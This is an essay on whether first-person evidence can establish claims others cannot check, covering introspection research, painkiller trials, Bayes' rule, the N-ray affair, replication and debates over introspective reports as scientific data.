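# Whether first-person evidence can establish claims that others cannot check

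## First-person evidence and five kinds of claim it is used to support

First-person evidence is the evidence a person gets from having an experience rather than hearing or reading about it. Someone with toothache has it, and so does a meditator who notices a change in her attention. Doctors rely on it when they ask patients where it hurts, and religious teachers appeal to it when they tell pupils to try a practice for themselves. Philosophers disagree about its standing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on evidence, much traditional theory of knowledge treated private experience as the evidence for everything else a person believes, while many philosophers of science came to think of evidence as something that several people can share.

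A woman with a headache takes two paracetamol tablets at three o'clock and notices at four that her head has stopped hurting. She tells a colleague that the pain has gone and that the tablets did it. The easing of the pain is an experience that only she has. Her statement that the pain has gone is a report, which her colleague can hear, write down and compare with what she said yesterday. Her statement that the tablets did it is an explanation, which goes well beyond what she felt because it depends on whether her head would still have hurt at four if she hadn't taken them.

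What a person reports can differ from what they experience, and some experiences go unreported. The woman might say her head is fine to end a conversation, and a baby with earache makes no statement. The International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) says in the notes to its 2020 definition of pain that others should respect a person's report of pain, but that speech is only one of several behaviours that express it, and a creature that cannot communicate may still be in pain.

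Reporting a pain in part of the body also doesn't commit the speaker to anything being wrong there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pain* contrasts this with saying that one sees a dark patch on the back of one's hand, which is false if the speaker is hallucinating and the skin is clear. Someone who says she feels a sharp pain there can be right even when nothing is wrong with the hand, as in some chronic pain that originates in the central nervous system.

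### The five kinds

An *experience claim* is about how things now feel or seem to the speaker, such as "my head hurts". The speaker may be lying or may have picked a poor word. Whether she can also be sincerely mistaken is disputed.

A *cause claim* is about what produced a change in the speaker, such as "the tablet cured my headache". The speaker can sincerely and correctly report that she had a headache at three and none at four, and still be wrong that the tablet cured it, if the headache was about to go away anyway.

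A *witness claim* is about a past event in the world that only the speaker observed. Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a deliberately trivial example in *Scientific Evidence, Legal Evidence, Rational Evidence* (2007), an essay on why courts and scientists exclude some good evidence. He states that he is wearing white socks as he types, at 8:33 in the evening of 18 August 2007. Such a claim could be false because of poor eyesight, poor memory or dishonesty, but it is about a physical fact rather than a feeling.

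A *practice claim* has the form "follow this procedure and you will experience this result". For example, if you stare at a red spot of light, you will see a green after-image. In *Intersubjective Science*, the psychologist Max Velmans (1999) argues that the whole empirical method has this form, in physics as much as in the study of consciousness. A practice claim fails when other people follow the procedure and don't experience the result. However, Velmans's full statement of the method assumes that the observers have similar perceptual and cognitive systems, and its conditions include their attentiveness and training. These conditions are reasonable, but they let a defender of the claim blame every failure on the person who tried the procedure.

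Lastly, an *observer-bound claim* is one that, if true, would give evidence to only one observer. Suppose a dying man believes that his experiences will continue after death, in a place from which no message can return. If he is right, only he will find out. Nobody, including him, could ever find out that he was wrong.

### Well placed on the pain, badly placed on the cause

The woman knows a good deal about her headache but very little about what ended it. In *Telling More Than We Can Know: Verbal Reports on Mental Processes*, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) explain this kind of gap by distinguishing the contents of a mind from the processes that produce them. People know what they are attending to and what sensations they have, and they know their emotions and plans better than onlookers do. They may have no access at all to the processes behind their judgements,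 and they are bad at noticing the limits of what they know.

Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this. Women read a long file about an applicant for a counselling job at a crisis centre. The experimenters varied five details: whether the file described the applicant as attractive, whether it gave her superb academic credentials, whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, whether she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated how much they liked her and how sympathetic, intelligent and flexible they thought she was. Then they said how much each detail had influenced each rating. A separate group, who never saw a file, guessed how such details would influence them.

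On intelligence, the readers' accounts correlated at 0.94 with the real effects of the details, and the outsiders' guesses at 0.98. On liking, sympathy and flexibility, the readers' accounts correlated at −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the outsiders did about as badly. Readers and outsiders agreed closely on all four ratings, though only the readers had made the judgements. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that both groups were drawing on the same common beliefs about what influences people, and that the readers were not observing their own minds at work. Each correlation is based on only five details, so no single figure deserves much weight, but the close agreement between the two groups is harder to dismiss.

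Newer work is more favourable to introspection. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between homes to rent, or between films, which differed on nine attributes. They then asked each person how much weight they had given each attribute, and compared the answers with the weights that best fitted the person's choices. The average correlation was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another, and 0.57 for films. Observers who saw all of a person's choices, and had a financial incentive to be accurate, estimated the weights less accurately than the person did. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have mistaken the causes of a mental process for the process itself, and then faulted people for failing to introspect the causes.

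None of this helps the woman with the headache much. Someone choosing a home may well be aware of weighing a good kitchen against traffic noise, but a painkiller works in the body, and the woman is aware at most that her pain eases. If the complaint about causes is right, her position is even weaker, because causes were never a proper target of introspection.

She will probably still feel sure. Nisbett and Wilson expect people to be confident about a cause when there are few candidates and the one they pick is plausible, is easy to notice, and has occurred with the outcome before. A tablet meets all these conditions whether or not it had any effect. Someone who takes a tablet for every headache also never sees how her headaches go without one.

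Trials supply the comparison she lacks. Cochrane's *Oral paracetamol for treatment of acute episodic tension-type headache in adults* reviews 23 trials in people with frequent tension-type headaches, which get better over time even without treatment. Two hours after taking 1,000 mg of paracetamol, 59 people in 100 had no pain or only mild pain, compared with 49 in 100 after a placebo. If paracetamol never prolongs a headache that would have eased on the placebo, then 10 of those 59 people, or about one in six, got relief because of the drug. The trials do not show which ten, and it is hard to see how a person could tell from her relief that she was one of them.

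The evidence for the tablets is even weaker at one hour. Diener, Gold and Hagen (2014), in *Use of a fixed combination of acetylsalicylic acid, acetaminophen and caffeine*, pooled four trials and found that 6.1% of headaches treated with paracetamol had gone completely after an hour, compared with 5.4% of those treated with placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Alnasser, Alhumrran and colleagues (2023), in *Paracetamol versus ibuprofen in treating episodic tension-type headache*, drew partly on the same trials and likewise found a clear advantage over placebo at two hours but not at one.

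### Two senses of "others cannot check"

As far as a reader knows, only Yudkowsky was in the room to look at his socks, but a visitor would have seen the same socks that he saw. Other people can't check them simply because they weren't there at the time. The woman's colleague, however, could sit beside her all afternoon and still not feel her headache. The *Pain* entry calls pains private in this strong sense, and contrasts them with an apple on a table, which other people can see in much the same way as its owner does.

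Ludwig Wittgenstein relied on a similar distinction when he asked whether there could be a language that only one person understands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* explains that he meant a language whose words refer to things necessarily inaccessible to anyone but the speaker. A diary in a personal code would not qualify, because somebody else could in principle decipher it.

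Velmans would object that the contrast is too sharp, because every observation is private to whoever makes it. Two people who look at a lamp have two experiences, and neither can have the other's. But he agrees that the lamp itself is publicly accessible, which seems right and suggests a better way to draw the contrast. Other people could have looked at the socks, which exist outside the speaker's experience. For the headache, they could at best examine something related to it, such as nerve activity, and according to IASP's notes, nobody can infer pain from activity in sensory neurons alone.

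Cause claims fall between these cases. Nobody else can feel the woman's relief, but thousands of people can take tablets and report on their own relief, which is how researchers arrived at the figures above. Other people can also try out a practice claim. A pupil cannot have her teacher's experience, but she can try to have one of the same kind. With an observer-bound claim, trying does not help the rest of the world, because a second man who died holding the same belief might get evidence of his own but would also be unable to send it back.

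### "For me" and "for us"

A person can have good grounds for believing something that a group has good reason to exclude from its shared knowledge. Yudkowsky imagines a police commissioner who tells a friend, in confidence, that a certain man runs the city's crime. The friend would be foolish to insult that man, so the commissioner's word must be strong evidence. Yet a court will not imprison anyone on that evidence, and Yudkowsky thinks this is right because commissioners would come to abuse the power to jail people on their word. Scientists also have a publicity requirement, under which evidence must come from methods that different investigators can use and that lead them to agree. The claim about the white socks fails this requirement because a reader has no experiment to run, though the reader may still believe it.

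"It establishes the claim for me" means that the claim is probable enough given all the evidence I have. "It establishes the claim for us" means that the claim meets a standard that some group has set for itself. The claim is the same in both cases, and if it is true, it is true for everybody, but the evidence and the standard differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on evidence illustrates the difference in evidence with a headache. The sufferer is justified in believing that her head hurts, and other people may be too, but her evidence is the headache itself, while theirs is only her testimony and behaviour.

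### Bayes' rule in odds form

How far a piece of evidence should move someone is a question with an exact answer, provided that she can put numbers to it. Odds of 3 to 1 on a claim mean that it is three times as probable as its denial, which is a probability of 75%. Bayes' rule, in the form that Arbital's *Bayes' rule* sets out, gives the odds after the evidence comes in:

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

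The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 favours the claim and a ratio below 1 counts against it. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however vivid the evidence is.

Suppose the woman has two identical packets, one of paracetamol and one of dummy tablets, and picks one by tossing a coin. Her prior odds of having the paracetamol are 1 to 1. Two hours after the dose, her headache is mild or gone. On the Cochrane figures, the likelihood ratio is 59/49, or about 1.2, so her odds rise to about 1.2 to 1 and her probability of having taken paracetamol rises from 50% to about 55%. If the headache had persisted, the ratio would have been 41/51, or about 0.8, and the probability would have fallen to about 45%.

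Her certainty about the relief makes no difference to this result. She may be as sure as anyone can be that the pain has eased, and the ratio is still 1.2, because it depends on how often the same relief follows a dummy. (The example asks which tablets she took. Whether they brought about her relief is a further question, and the estimate of one in six above is an answer to that.)

For any piece of first-person evidence, we can ask whether the experience is as the person reports it, whether it supports the further claim she bases on it, and whether that support can pass to another person. In the example with the packets, the experience is very probably as she reports it, and it gives slight support to the claim that she took paracetamol. How much of that support reaches her colleague depends on her reliability. If she would say that the pain had eased when it had, and only then, her report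 has the same likelihood ratio for him as the relief has for her. The dying man's family cannot get this kind of support, because no report of what he finds will reach them.

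## Why science asks for results that others can check

The woman's colleague can judge her report of relief because he knows her. A physicist who reads about a new effect in a journal usually knows nothing about the person who observed it, and may be about to spend years building on it. The publicity requirement is meant for readers like this physicist.

Science asks for results that others can check because people can be certain of something and still be wrong. An observer who makes a mistake will tend to make it again when she looks again. Other observers make mistakes too, but not always the same ones, so when several people agree, they have evidence that none of them could have got by repeating the observation alone.

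### Conviction

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the best-known defence of requiring results that others can check. In *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper (1959) separates the psychology of knowledge, or how people come to hold their ideas, from its logic, or whether a statement can be justified. A scientist's feeling of certainty, however strong, is a psychological fact about her and cannot justify the statement she is certain of. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Popper on scientific objectivity* (2016), he adds that a scientist's full conviction doesn't impress her colleagues and only challenges them to find the fault. He thinks objectivity comes from this half-friendly, half-hostile criticism, not from each scientist's efforts to be impartial.

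Popper therefore proposes that science should admit only statements that different people can test. He compares this rule to the rules of chess and doesn't claim to have discovered it in nature or in logic. He asks philosophers to accept it if they can accept its consequences.

People can clearly be certain and wrong, but Popper's claim that conviction *never* justifies a statement is less obvious. The woman's certainty was good evidence that her head hurt but poor evidence that the tablets cured it, so the strength of conviction as evidence seems to depend on how often it has been right about that sort of claim. Popper's "never" is easier to defend as a rule about what scientists should accept from one another, since a reader can rarely tell whether another scientist's conviction is of the reliable sort.

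### How much agreement is worth

Suppose that observers always report a faint glow when there is one, and that each has a one-in-three chance of reporting a glow when there is none. A single report of a glow then has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the observers' mistakes are independent, the ratios multiply, so five such reports have a combined ratio of 3⁵ = 243.

A common fault, such as a flaw in the apparatus or a shared expectation, could make all five observers report a glow whether or not it was there. If the chance of such a fault is 10%, the probability of five reports when there is no glow is 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/243, or about 0.104. The likelihood ratio then drops from 243 to about 9.6. Even with a hundred observers, it would be only about 10. In general, if the probability of a common fault is *c*, the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1/*c*, however many reports agree.

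The same calculation applies to one person who looks five times. She brings the same eyes, equipment and hopes to every attempt, so *c* is larger. If *c* is 50%, the ratio can never exceed 2, however often she looks. Repetition helps with random error, but someone who weighs a parcel ten times on scales that read 50 grams heavy gets a precise answer that is 50 grams too high.

So the difference between solitary and shared observation is a matter of degree. A lone observer can lower *c* by changing her instruments or by keeping herself from knowing which result to expect. A group can have a high *c* if its members learned to observe from the same teacher, which was a problem in early introspective psychology. Agreement is valuable only to the extent that the people who agree could have made mistakes independently. A French discovery at the start of the twentieth century shows what can happen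 when observers' mistakes are not independent.

### The N-ray affair

In 1903 René Blondlot, a distinguished physicist at the University of Nancy, announced a new form of radiation, which he called N-rays after the city. In *What Ever Happened to n-Rays?*, the psychologist Terence Hines points out that physicists had reported several new radiations in the previous dozen years, including X-rays, so another was no great surprise.

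Nobody could see the rays. An observer sat in a dark room, watched a tiny electric spark or a patch of phosphorescent paint, and judged whether it brightened slightly when the rays fell on it. Blondlot's *"N" Rays*, a collection of his papers, includes instructions for a simple version of the test. The reader paints spots of calcium sulphide on black card, exposes them to light, and takes the card into a dark room, where some of the spots run together into a blur. If she then brings a knife or a clenched fist near, the spots should become distinct. Blondlot also passed the rays through an aluminium prism, which he believed spread them into a spectrum, and reported refractive indices for them to as many as four decimal places.

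Confirmations came quickly. Hines counts at least 30 papers in under a year. The Spectator's *Science and Accuracy* (1907), drawing on a newspaper's account of a study by the French psychologist Henri Piéron, reports 176 original papers on the rays between 1903 and 1906. It lists the physicists Charpentier and Becquerel among those who confirmed Blondlot's observations. Experimenters reported that nerves and muscles gave off the rays, and that a steel bar stopped emitting them when exposed to chloroform.

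Many other physicists, especially in England and Germany, saw no sign of Blondlot's rays. According to Blondlot, the observer had to stay completely passive, without looking straight at the screen or straining to see it, as an Impressionist painter would look at a landscape. This took practice, and some people never managed it. He also reported that the rays brightened a surface for someone directly in front of it but dimmed it for someone viewing it from a steep angle, so demonstrating the effect to an audience was pointless. A real effect could have any of these features. Astronomers, for example, look slightly to one side of a faint star to see it. But together, these conditions let believers blame every failure on the observer while still counting successes as evidence for the rays.

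Blondlot did try to avoid relying on the eye by photographing the spark. He moved the plate from side to side every five seconds so that one half recorded the spark with the rays and the other half without them. In 39 of about forty trials, the image was brighter on the side with the rays. He blamed the one failure on a badly adjusted spark.

In the summer of 1904, physicists who had failed to find the rays discussed the problem at a meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science. The Skeptic's *The Blondlot Bombshell* recounts that they chose one of their group, Robert W. Wood, an optics expert from Johns Hopkins University, to go to Nancy. Wood stayed for at least three hours and described what happened in a letter to *Nature*, which Hines reprints.

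Wood could not see the spark brighten. His hosts said his eyes weren't sensitive enough, so he asked them to watch the screen and call out when he put his hand in the path of the rays. They never got it right. At one point they called out bright and dark alternately while his hand was still.

Blondlot and his assistant then showed Wood the spectrum. The beam was about three millimetres wide, yet they claimed to find bright and dark lines in it less than a tenth of a millimetre apart, and told him that this was one of the rays' astonishing properties. Wood removed the prism in the dark. According to the American Physical Society's *September 1904*, Blondlot, asked to repeat the observation, insisted he saw the same pattern. Wood then asked the two men whether he had set the prism with its edge to the left or to the right. They were wrong in all three trials and blamed fatigue. In another test,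 a steel file was supposed to make a dim clock face easier to see. Wood secretly replaced it with a piece of wood of the same size, and the observer still reported seeing the clock better.

These tests are not equally strong. Someone guessing left or right would get all three trials wrong one time in eight, while someone who could tell, and was right 95% of the time, would do so one time in 8,000. The result therefore favours guessing by about 1,000 to 1, but tired observers would also have been guessing, so fatigue explains it just as well. Fatigue does not explain the result of the prism test. A tired man should have lost the pattern, but Blondlot kept finding it without the prism that he thought produced it. The swapped file is weaker evidence, because Blondlot's own list of sources included compressed wood, and a clenched fist was supposed to work as well. A defender could have said that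 the rays came from the wood or from Wood's hand.

Wood also questioned the photographs. He estimated that the spark's brightness varied by 25%. Blondlot had argued that such changes would even out over many exposures, which is right if they are random. But the person moving the plate knew which side was which, and could unintentionally give one side 10% more light by adding half a second to each five-second exposure. Wood proposed taking a dozen or more photographs with two sealed screens that looked identical. One would contain wet paper, which was supposed to block the rays, and the other dry paper. One person would choose the screens and keep the record while another, who did not know the choice, exposed the plates.

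The French journal *Revue Scientifique* proposed a simpler test of N-rays, in which Blondlot would say which of several identical sealed boxes held tempered steel and which held lead. The Spectator reports that he refused, saying the phenomena were too delicate, and left everyone to form an opinion from their own experiments or their confidence in other people's. Publication on N-rays almost stopped, and Piéron attributed the belief in them to auto-suggestion.

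Even without any dishonesty, the 30 confirmations were weak evidence because the people who made them shared a fault. They had read that the spark would brighten, they usually knew when the rays were on, and they were judging a barely visible change. In the terms used above, *c* was high and the thirtieth paper added almost nothing. People who saw nothing also had less reason to publish, since Blondlot's instructions gave them grounds to blame themselves. Wood's handful of trials outweighed the confirmations because his hosts didn't know where his hand was, so what they expected to see could differ from what was in front of them.

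### Data, methods and results

People who say science must be public can mean several things. Data are public if others can inspect the records. Methods are public if others can carry them out, and results are public if others who do so get the same answer. Blondlot's work on N-rays was public in the first two senses, since he published his photographs and explained how to make the screens, down to the choice of brush. It failed only on results, and that failure took more than a year to settle the matter.

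Psychologists and statisticians distinguish reproducibility from replication. Social Science Space's *A Psychologist Explains Replication and Why It's Not the Same as Reproducibility* (2025) uses "reproducibility" for getting the same answer from the same data, and "replication" for repeating the study with new data. Research can be reproducible and still wrong. For example, anyone who measured Blondlot's plates would have found one side darker than the other, even though the N-rays he reported do not exist.

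The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reproducibility of Scientific Results* divides replication into direct and conceptual. A direct replication follows the original closely to see whether the result recurs. In a conceptual replication, the experimenter deliberately changes something important, either to find out how general the result is or to test the same hypothesis in another way. Direct replication protects against flukes but can carry a flaw in the procedure from one laboratory to the next. Conceptual replication protects better against such flaws, because a new procedure would need a new flaw that happened to give the same answer. But a failed conceptual replication is hard to interpret, since the change itself may have caused the failure. Blondlot's photographs were a sort of conceptual replication of what he had seen by eye, but the operator still knew what the photographic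 plate was supposed to show.

*The Quantification of Replicability* (Alongi et al., 2026) cites the Open Science Collaboration's attempt to repeat 100 psychology studies. Of the original studies, 97% had reported statistically significant effects, compared with 36% of the replications. The effects in the replications were, on average, about half as large as the original ones. The psychologists Zwaan et al. say that a finding goes from being a single observation to being scientific evidence once others can reproduce the procedure and replicate the finding. By that standard, many of the original findings were not yet scientific evidence.

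The figure of 36% does not mean that the other studies were false. Suppose an effect is real, and the first study estimated its size correctly but only just reached significance. An identical second study then has about an even chance of missing the threshold. *The Difference Between "Replicable" and "Not Replicable" Is Not Itself Scientifically Replicable* (2026) raises a similar objection to reducing replications to a pass or a fail and then using the pass rate to judge a finding or a whole field. On this view, replication remains useful for estimating how large an effect is and how much it varies between settings, and for checking whether the instruments are measuring properly. If that is right, whether others can check a result is a matter of degree, and accepting or rejecting the result on the basis of one repeat is too crude.

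Davis-Stober et al. (2025), in *How can we make sound replication decisions*, call independent verification a cornerstone of science, but note that limited time and money force researchers to choose which findings to repeat. Most published results therefore could be checked but haven't been. A reader who trusts one of these results is relying on the author's word, though others could still check it and show that it is wrong.

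### Events that happen once

Popper writes that "non-reproducible single occurrences are of no significance to science". In his account, scientists should reject a theory only when they find a reproducible effect that contradicts it, and a few stray observations are not enough. Without such a rule, a single experimental error could overturn a well-tested theory. He even allows scientists to assume that a measurement nobody can repeat was a mistake.

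Some events happen only once, though. Yudkowsky's *Scientific Evidence, Legal Evidence, Rational Evidence* defines science as knowledge that is public and reproducible, and a reader asked in the comments whether that excludes a paper about one particular supernova. Yudkowsky replied that the data are scientific evidence because astronomers use them to form generalisations about supernovae, whereas the statement that a certain telescope recorded a certain flash is history. The reply is consistent, but it doesn't explain why astronomers trust the record of the flash. Often the reason is that several observatories recorded the same explosion.

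The argument about common faults suggests a better answer. Agreement is good evidence only if the observers could have gone wrong separately, and a single event can have several such observers. In September 2015, two detectors in the United States, about 3,000 kilometres apart, recorded the same brief signal within a hundredth of a second of each other. It came from the collision of two black holes, which nobody can repeat. Physicists accepted the signal as the first direct detection of gravitational waves, ripples in space and time. Popper could accept this too, because other collisions have since produced similar signals, but the first signal was strong evidence before any of those were detected.

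Fieldwork is harder to check because an anthropologist who spends a year in a village is often the only outside observer, and a colleague who arrives ten years later finds different people there. Margaret Mead described an easy-going adolescence in Samoa in 1928. Derek Freeman, who had worked mostly on another island and in later decades, contradicted her in 1983, and anthropologists have argued ever since over how much of the disagreement comes from the place, the period or the observers. Field notes and recordings can make the data public, and a restudy can test the more general claims, but what one person saw on one afternoon still rests on that person's word.

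### The experimenter's regress

The sociologist Harry Collins raised a deeper problem with replication in the 1980s. *Scientific Promise* (2026), a paper on the philosophy of experiment, describes his studies of replication in physics. He found that written instructions are not enough, because success depends on skills that scientists learn by working alongside someone who already has them. So when a second laboratory fails to get a result, its members may have done the experiment badly.

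Collins's main example was an earlier search for gravitational waves. Around 1970 the physicist Joseph Weber reported that he had detected them with large aluminium bars, but other groups who built similar bars found nothing. To decide who had the better detector, scientists needed to know which result was right. That depended on whether there were waves of that strength to detect, and they needed a good detector to find out. Collins called this circle the experimenter's regress. He concluded that experiments alone do not end such disputes, and that scientists' judgements of one another help settle them.

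The physicist and historian Allan Franklin replied that scientists can solve this problem by testing the detector on something already known. Weber's critics fed pulses of known energy into their bars and showed that they could detect the pulses, and that Weber's method of analysing the data detected them less well. They also found mistakes in Weber's work. He had reported that his detector and another laboratory's registered signals at the same moments, but because of a mix-up over time zones, the records he was comparing were about four hours apart. Collins answered that an artificial pulse is a fair test only if real waves resemble it, which was one of the things in dispute.

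Collins is right that calibration rests on a further assumption, but physicists can debate that assumption separately, and it is usually less contentious than the original claim. The regress seems most serious when nobody can produce a known signal, or when the person making the claim refuses every test that uses one.

Wood's hand was a known signal of this kind. Even if his eyes really were too dull to see N-rays, he knew where his hand was and could compare that with what his hosts called out. If they had been right twenty times in a row, he would have had excellent evidence that they could detect something he could not. Publicity in this sense requires that outsiders can check whether the skilled person's reports follow the facts, not that everyone shares the experience or skill.

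### Right to believe, too early to publish

Yudkowsky calls evidence such as his statement about the white socks rational but not scientific. *Scientific Evidence, Legal Evidence, Rational Evidence* treats the extra standards of science as practical choices, like the convention that a result counts as significant when chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. These standards are meant to protect a pool of especially reliable beliefs. Many sensible beliefs fall outside it, including the belief that Alexander the Great existed, for which we depend on Plutarch and other ancient writers. Yudkowsky adds that whatever science does admit must be real evidence by Bayes' rule, so scientists cannot make a worthless observation count by voting for it.

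Yudkowsky and Popper both regard the requirement that others can check a result as a convention, but they disagree about evidence that fails to meet it. Yudkowsky thinks private evidence can make a claim probable even though scientists do not accept the claim. Popper would not say this, because he denies that successful tests ever make a theory even probable.

His distinction explains how someone with private evidence can be right to rely on it while others are right not to. How bad each kind of mistake is depends on who makes it. If believing something false would be as bad as missing something true, it makes sense to act on any claim that is more than 50% probable. If a false belief would be 19 times as bad, the threshold is 19/20, or 95%. Someone choosing what to take for her own headache may be near the first case, and medical textbook editors are nearer the second. If a claim is 80%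 probable, she should act on it and they should leave it out.

A higher threshold explains why scientists ask for *more* evidence, but not why they ask for evidence that others can check. The police commissioner might be 99% reliable, but outsiders can't tell him from commissioners who are not. If they accepted private assurances from reliable commissioners, unreliable ones would soon offer them too.

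Blondlot's case shows that the distinction between scientific and rational evidence gives little comfort to the person who has the experience. When he declined the sealed boxes and left everyone to their own opinion, he in effect gave up the claim to scientific evidence and kept the claim to rational evidence. He wasn't entitled to that claim either, because what he saw in the dark had a likelihood ratio close to 1. He could have discovered this in an afternoon with the boxes, but not from the experience itself, which was presumably as vivid as ever.

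The examples of the commissioner and the socks are persuasive because people have been able to check many similar cases. From those cases we know that policemen tend to know about local criminals and that people rarely lie about their socks. Nobody had a record of that sort for people who watched faint sparks for N-rays. Where it is reasonable to trust private evidence, there is usually a public record of how reliable that type of evidence has been, and the person who has the experience needs that record as much as her audience does. Whether science may insist on such a record is disputed. In *Science, Publicity, and Consciousness*, Goldman (1997) rejects both the publicity requirement and the weaker demand that others should have confirmed that a method is reliable.

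## Whether reports of experience count as public data

Goldman rejects the publicity requirement because psychologists routinely rely on evidence that others cannot check. They ask people what they see, what they remember and how much something hurts, and they treat the answers as evidence about experience. If a volunteer says that a tone sounded louder the second time, no other investigator can observe her experience to confirm it.

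Three statements are each plausible, but they cannot all be true:

- Scientific evidence must meet the publicity requirement.
- Introspection, the means by which a person tells what she is experiencing, does not meet it, because nobody else can apply it to her experience.
- Psychologists get scientific evidence by relying on people's introspection.

Goldman denies that scientific evidence has to come from public methods. The philosopher Daniel Dennett denies that psychologists have to rely on introspection, since they can study what people believe about their experience without assuming that the beliefs are true. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini thinks a psychologist who records a report is using a public method, even though the person reporting has to introspect. Velmans thinks a physicist's observations are private in the same way as a volunteer's, so privacy is not a special problem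 for psychology.

### How much research relies on reports

Around 2000, doctors began to record a patient's own report of pain as a "fifth vital sign", next to temperature, pulse, breathing rate and blood pressure. A nurse can measure the other four without relying on what the patient says. *Verbal Reports on the Contents of Consciousness* (Nahmias, 2002) uses the recording of pain as a case study of how psychologists have treated such reports.

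Scientists who study consciousness rely on reports even more. *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* (2023) cites a 2022 survey in which these scientists had substantially more confidence in introspective reports than in behavioural or neural measures of conscious perception. *Falsification and consciousness* (2020) explains how reports are used to test theories. A theory predicts from physical data what a person is experiencing, and the researcher separately infers the experience, usually from the person's report. A mismatch counts against the theory only if the inference is right, so a bad report can make a true theory look false.

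A review of methods in cognitive science covered 53 papers, and in all but three of them people reported something they experienced. Some gave interviews or kept diaries. Others only pressed buttons, as in studies of binocular rivalry, where each eye sees a different picture and the volunteer indicates which one she is seeing at the moment. In the three exceptions, people meditated or played computer games while researchers recorded their brain activity. The reviewers noticed that scientists who used button presses rarely acknowledged that they were relying on anyone's experience.

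The reviewers started from work that is popular with advocates of first-person methods and aimed to cover the range of methods, so their figure of 50 papers out of 53 can't be generalised to the whole field. The figure also depends on counting button presses as reports, which a behaviourist might instead call responses to a stimulus. But in binocular rivalry, the pictures stay the same while what the volunteer sees keeps changing, so her presses can't simply be responses to the screen.

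### Goldman's case for dropping the requirement

Some people with damage to the visual part of the brain say they see nothing in part of their field of view. When asked to guess where a light is in that region, they do much better than chance. Researchers call this blindsight and conclude that the brain can process visual information without awareness. The guesses alone don't support this conclusion, because someone with ordinary sight would also locate the light. The conclusion also depends on the patients being right that they see nothing, which only they can tell.

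Cases like this support Goldman's argument against the publicity requirement. The patient's words are public, but the researcher uses them to learn about something private. In a passage quoted in Piccinini's blog post *First-person Data vs. Sense Data*, Goldman says that the scientist relies on the subject's introspection to disclose a private event, and that the event itself serves as evidence. He concludes that the requirement is wrong, because the research is good and introspection is not a public method.

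A defender of the requirement could instead propose a weaker rule, under which a scientist may use a method that only one person can apply, provided that others have confirmed its reliability. For example, a wine merchant can rely on a taster with a rare palate after checking her verdicts against the labels.

Goldman rejects this rule as well. To check introspection as the merchant checks his taster, an investigator would need another way to find out what people experience. Researchers treat brain activity and the ability to tell two stimuli apart as signs of experience only because they have found that these accompany what people report, so using them as a check assumes that introspection is reliable. Goldman later suggested that scientists trust their subjects' introspection because they trust their own, which nobody has independently validated either.

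Introspection might fail the rule because it is a bad method, so the argument needs a reason to think the rule is too strict for any method. Eyesight and memory provide one. An optician uses her own eyes to test a patient's, and a test of someone's memory depends on somebody else's memory or on a record that somebody has to read. If we accepted a method only after a wholly independent method had confirmed it, we could not accept any.

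The comparison with eyesight supports Goldman's argument less than it seems to. Although every check on eyesight relies on some perception, many don't rely on the eyes being tested, and people can fail them, as Blondlot did when Wood removed the prism. A defender of publicity can therefore require only that others be able to test a method in ways it might fail. Eyesight regularly passes such tests, but whether introspection does depends on what tests exist.

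Dropping the publicity requirement also makes it harder to keep bad methods out. Piccinini (2010), in *Scientific Methods Must Be Public, and Descriptive Experience Sampling Qualifies*, describes a procedure for seeing people's auras. The observer places someone against a white background, concentrates on the middle of the person's forehead for at least 30 seconds, and looks for a coloured halo at the edge of her vision. Piccinini says that most people who try this would see no aura, and that if science allowed private methods, it would have to accept the word of the gifted few who do. He had earlier called this kind of disagreement "epistemic divergence" in *Epistemic Divergence and the Publicity of Scientific Methods* (2002). Goldman could answer that seeing auras is unreliable, but without a publicity requirement, the aura-seer would not have to show others that her method is reliable.

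The aura example may be less clear than Piccinini makes it. Staring at a figure against a white wall can produce a coloured after-image around its edges, so it's quite possible that many people would see a halo. The method would then be public, but people would still not have auras. The observers' mistake would be to take the halo for an aura.

Piccinini also answers an argument, which he finds in Goldman, that the requirement would exclude good astronomy, because a lone astronomer may see something that no other person or instrument records. He replies that data need only be reproducible, and that another skilled observer at a telescope that night would have seen the same thing. This is a good reply for astronomy, but it makes pain harder to defend as public data, because nobody else could have observed the same headache. A report of pain can therefore be public data only if the person in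 pain is not the scientific observer.

### Dennett's data about belief

Dennett and Piccinini both treat the scientist as the observer. Dennett calls his method heterophenomenology, which roughly means the study of someone else's experience. The scientist records what a volunteer does, including the sounds she makes and the buttons she presses. He interprets these as statements, such as "I see the house" for a press of the left button, and compiles them into an account of how things seem to her. He takes no position yet on whether the account is true, but looks for whatever in her brain and surroundings explains why she believes it. An anthropologist can work in much the same way, recording everything villagers believe about a forest god before asking where the beliefs came from.

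The method satisfies the publicity requirement, since any number of scientists can study the recordings and argue about how to interpret them. It also works when people are wrong about themselves. Suppose a man is sure he can picture a whole page of a book, but he can't read out the bottom line. The scientist records that the man *believes* he has a detailed picture, and doesn't have to look for one in his brain.

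Blindsight is a harder case for heterophenomenology, because a neutral scientist knows only that the patients believe they see nothing, and they have vision without awareness only if that belief is true. In the discussion of *First-person Data vs. Sense Data*, Marcin Miłkowski defends Dennett by arguing that neutrality is only a starting point, and that the scientist goes on to compare the reports with behaviour and brain scans. Dennett probably intended this, but then heterophenomenology does not itself settle when to believe a report.

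Piccinini objects that beliefs are hidden too. If a volunteer is lying or thinking wishfully, her words are a poor guide even to what she believes. Inferring a belief from a report is risky in the same way as inferring a pain from it, so there seems to be no special reason to infer only beliefs. In *How to Improve on Heterophenomenology* (2010), he proposes six changes, including giving up neutrality about whether reports are true and using evidence besides reports.

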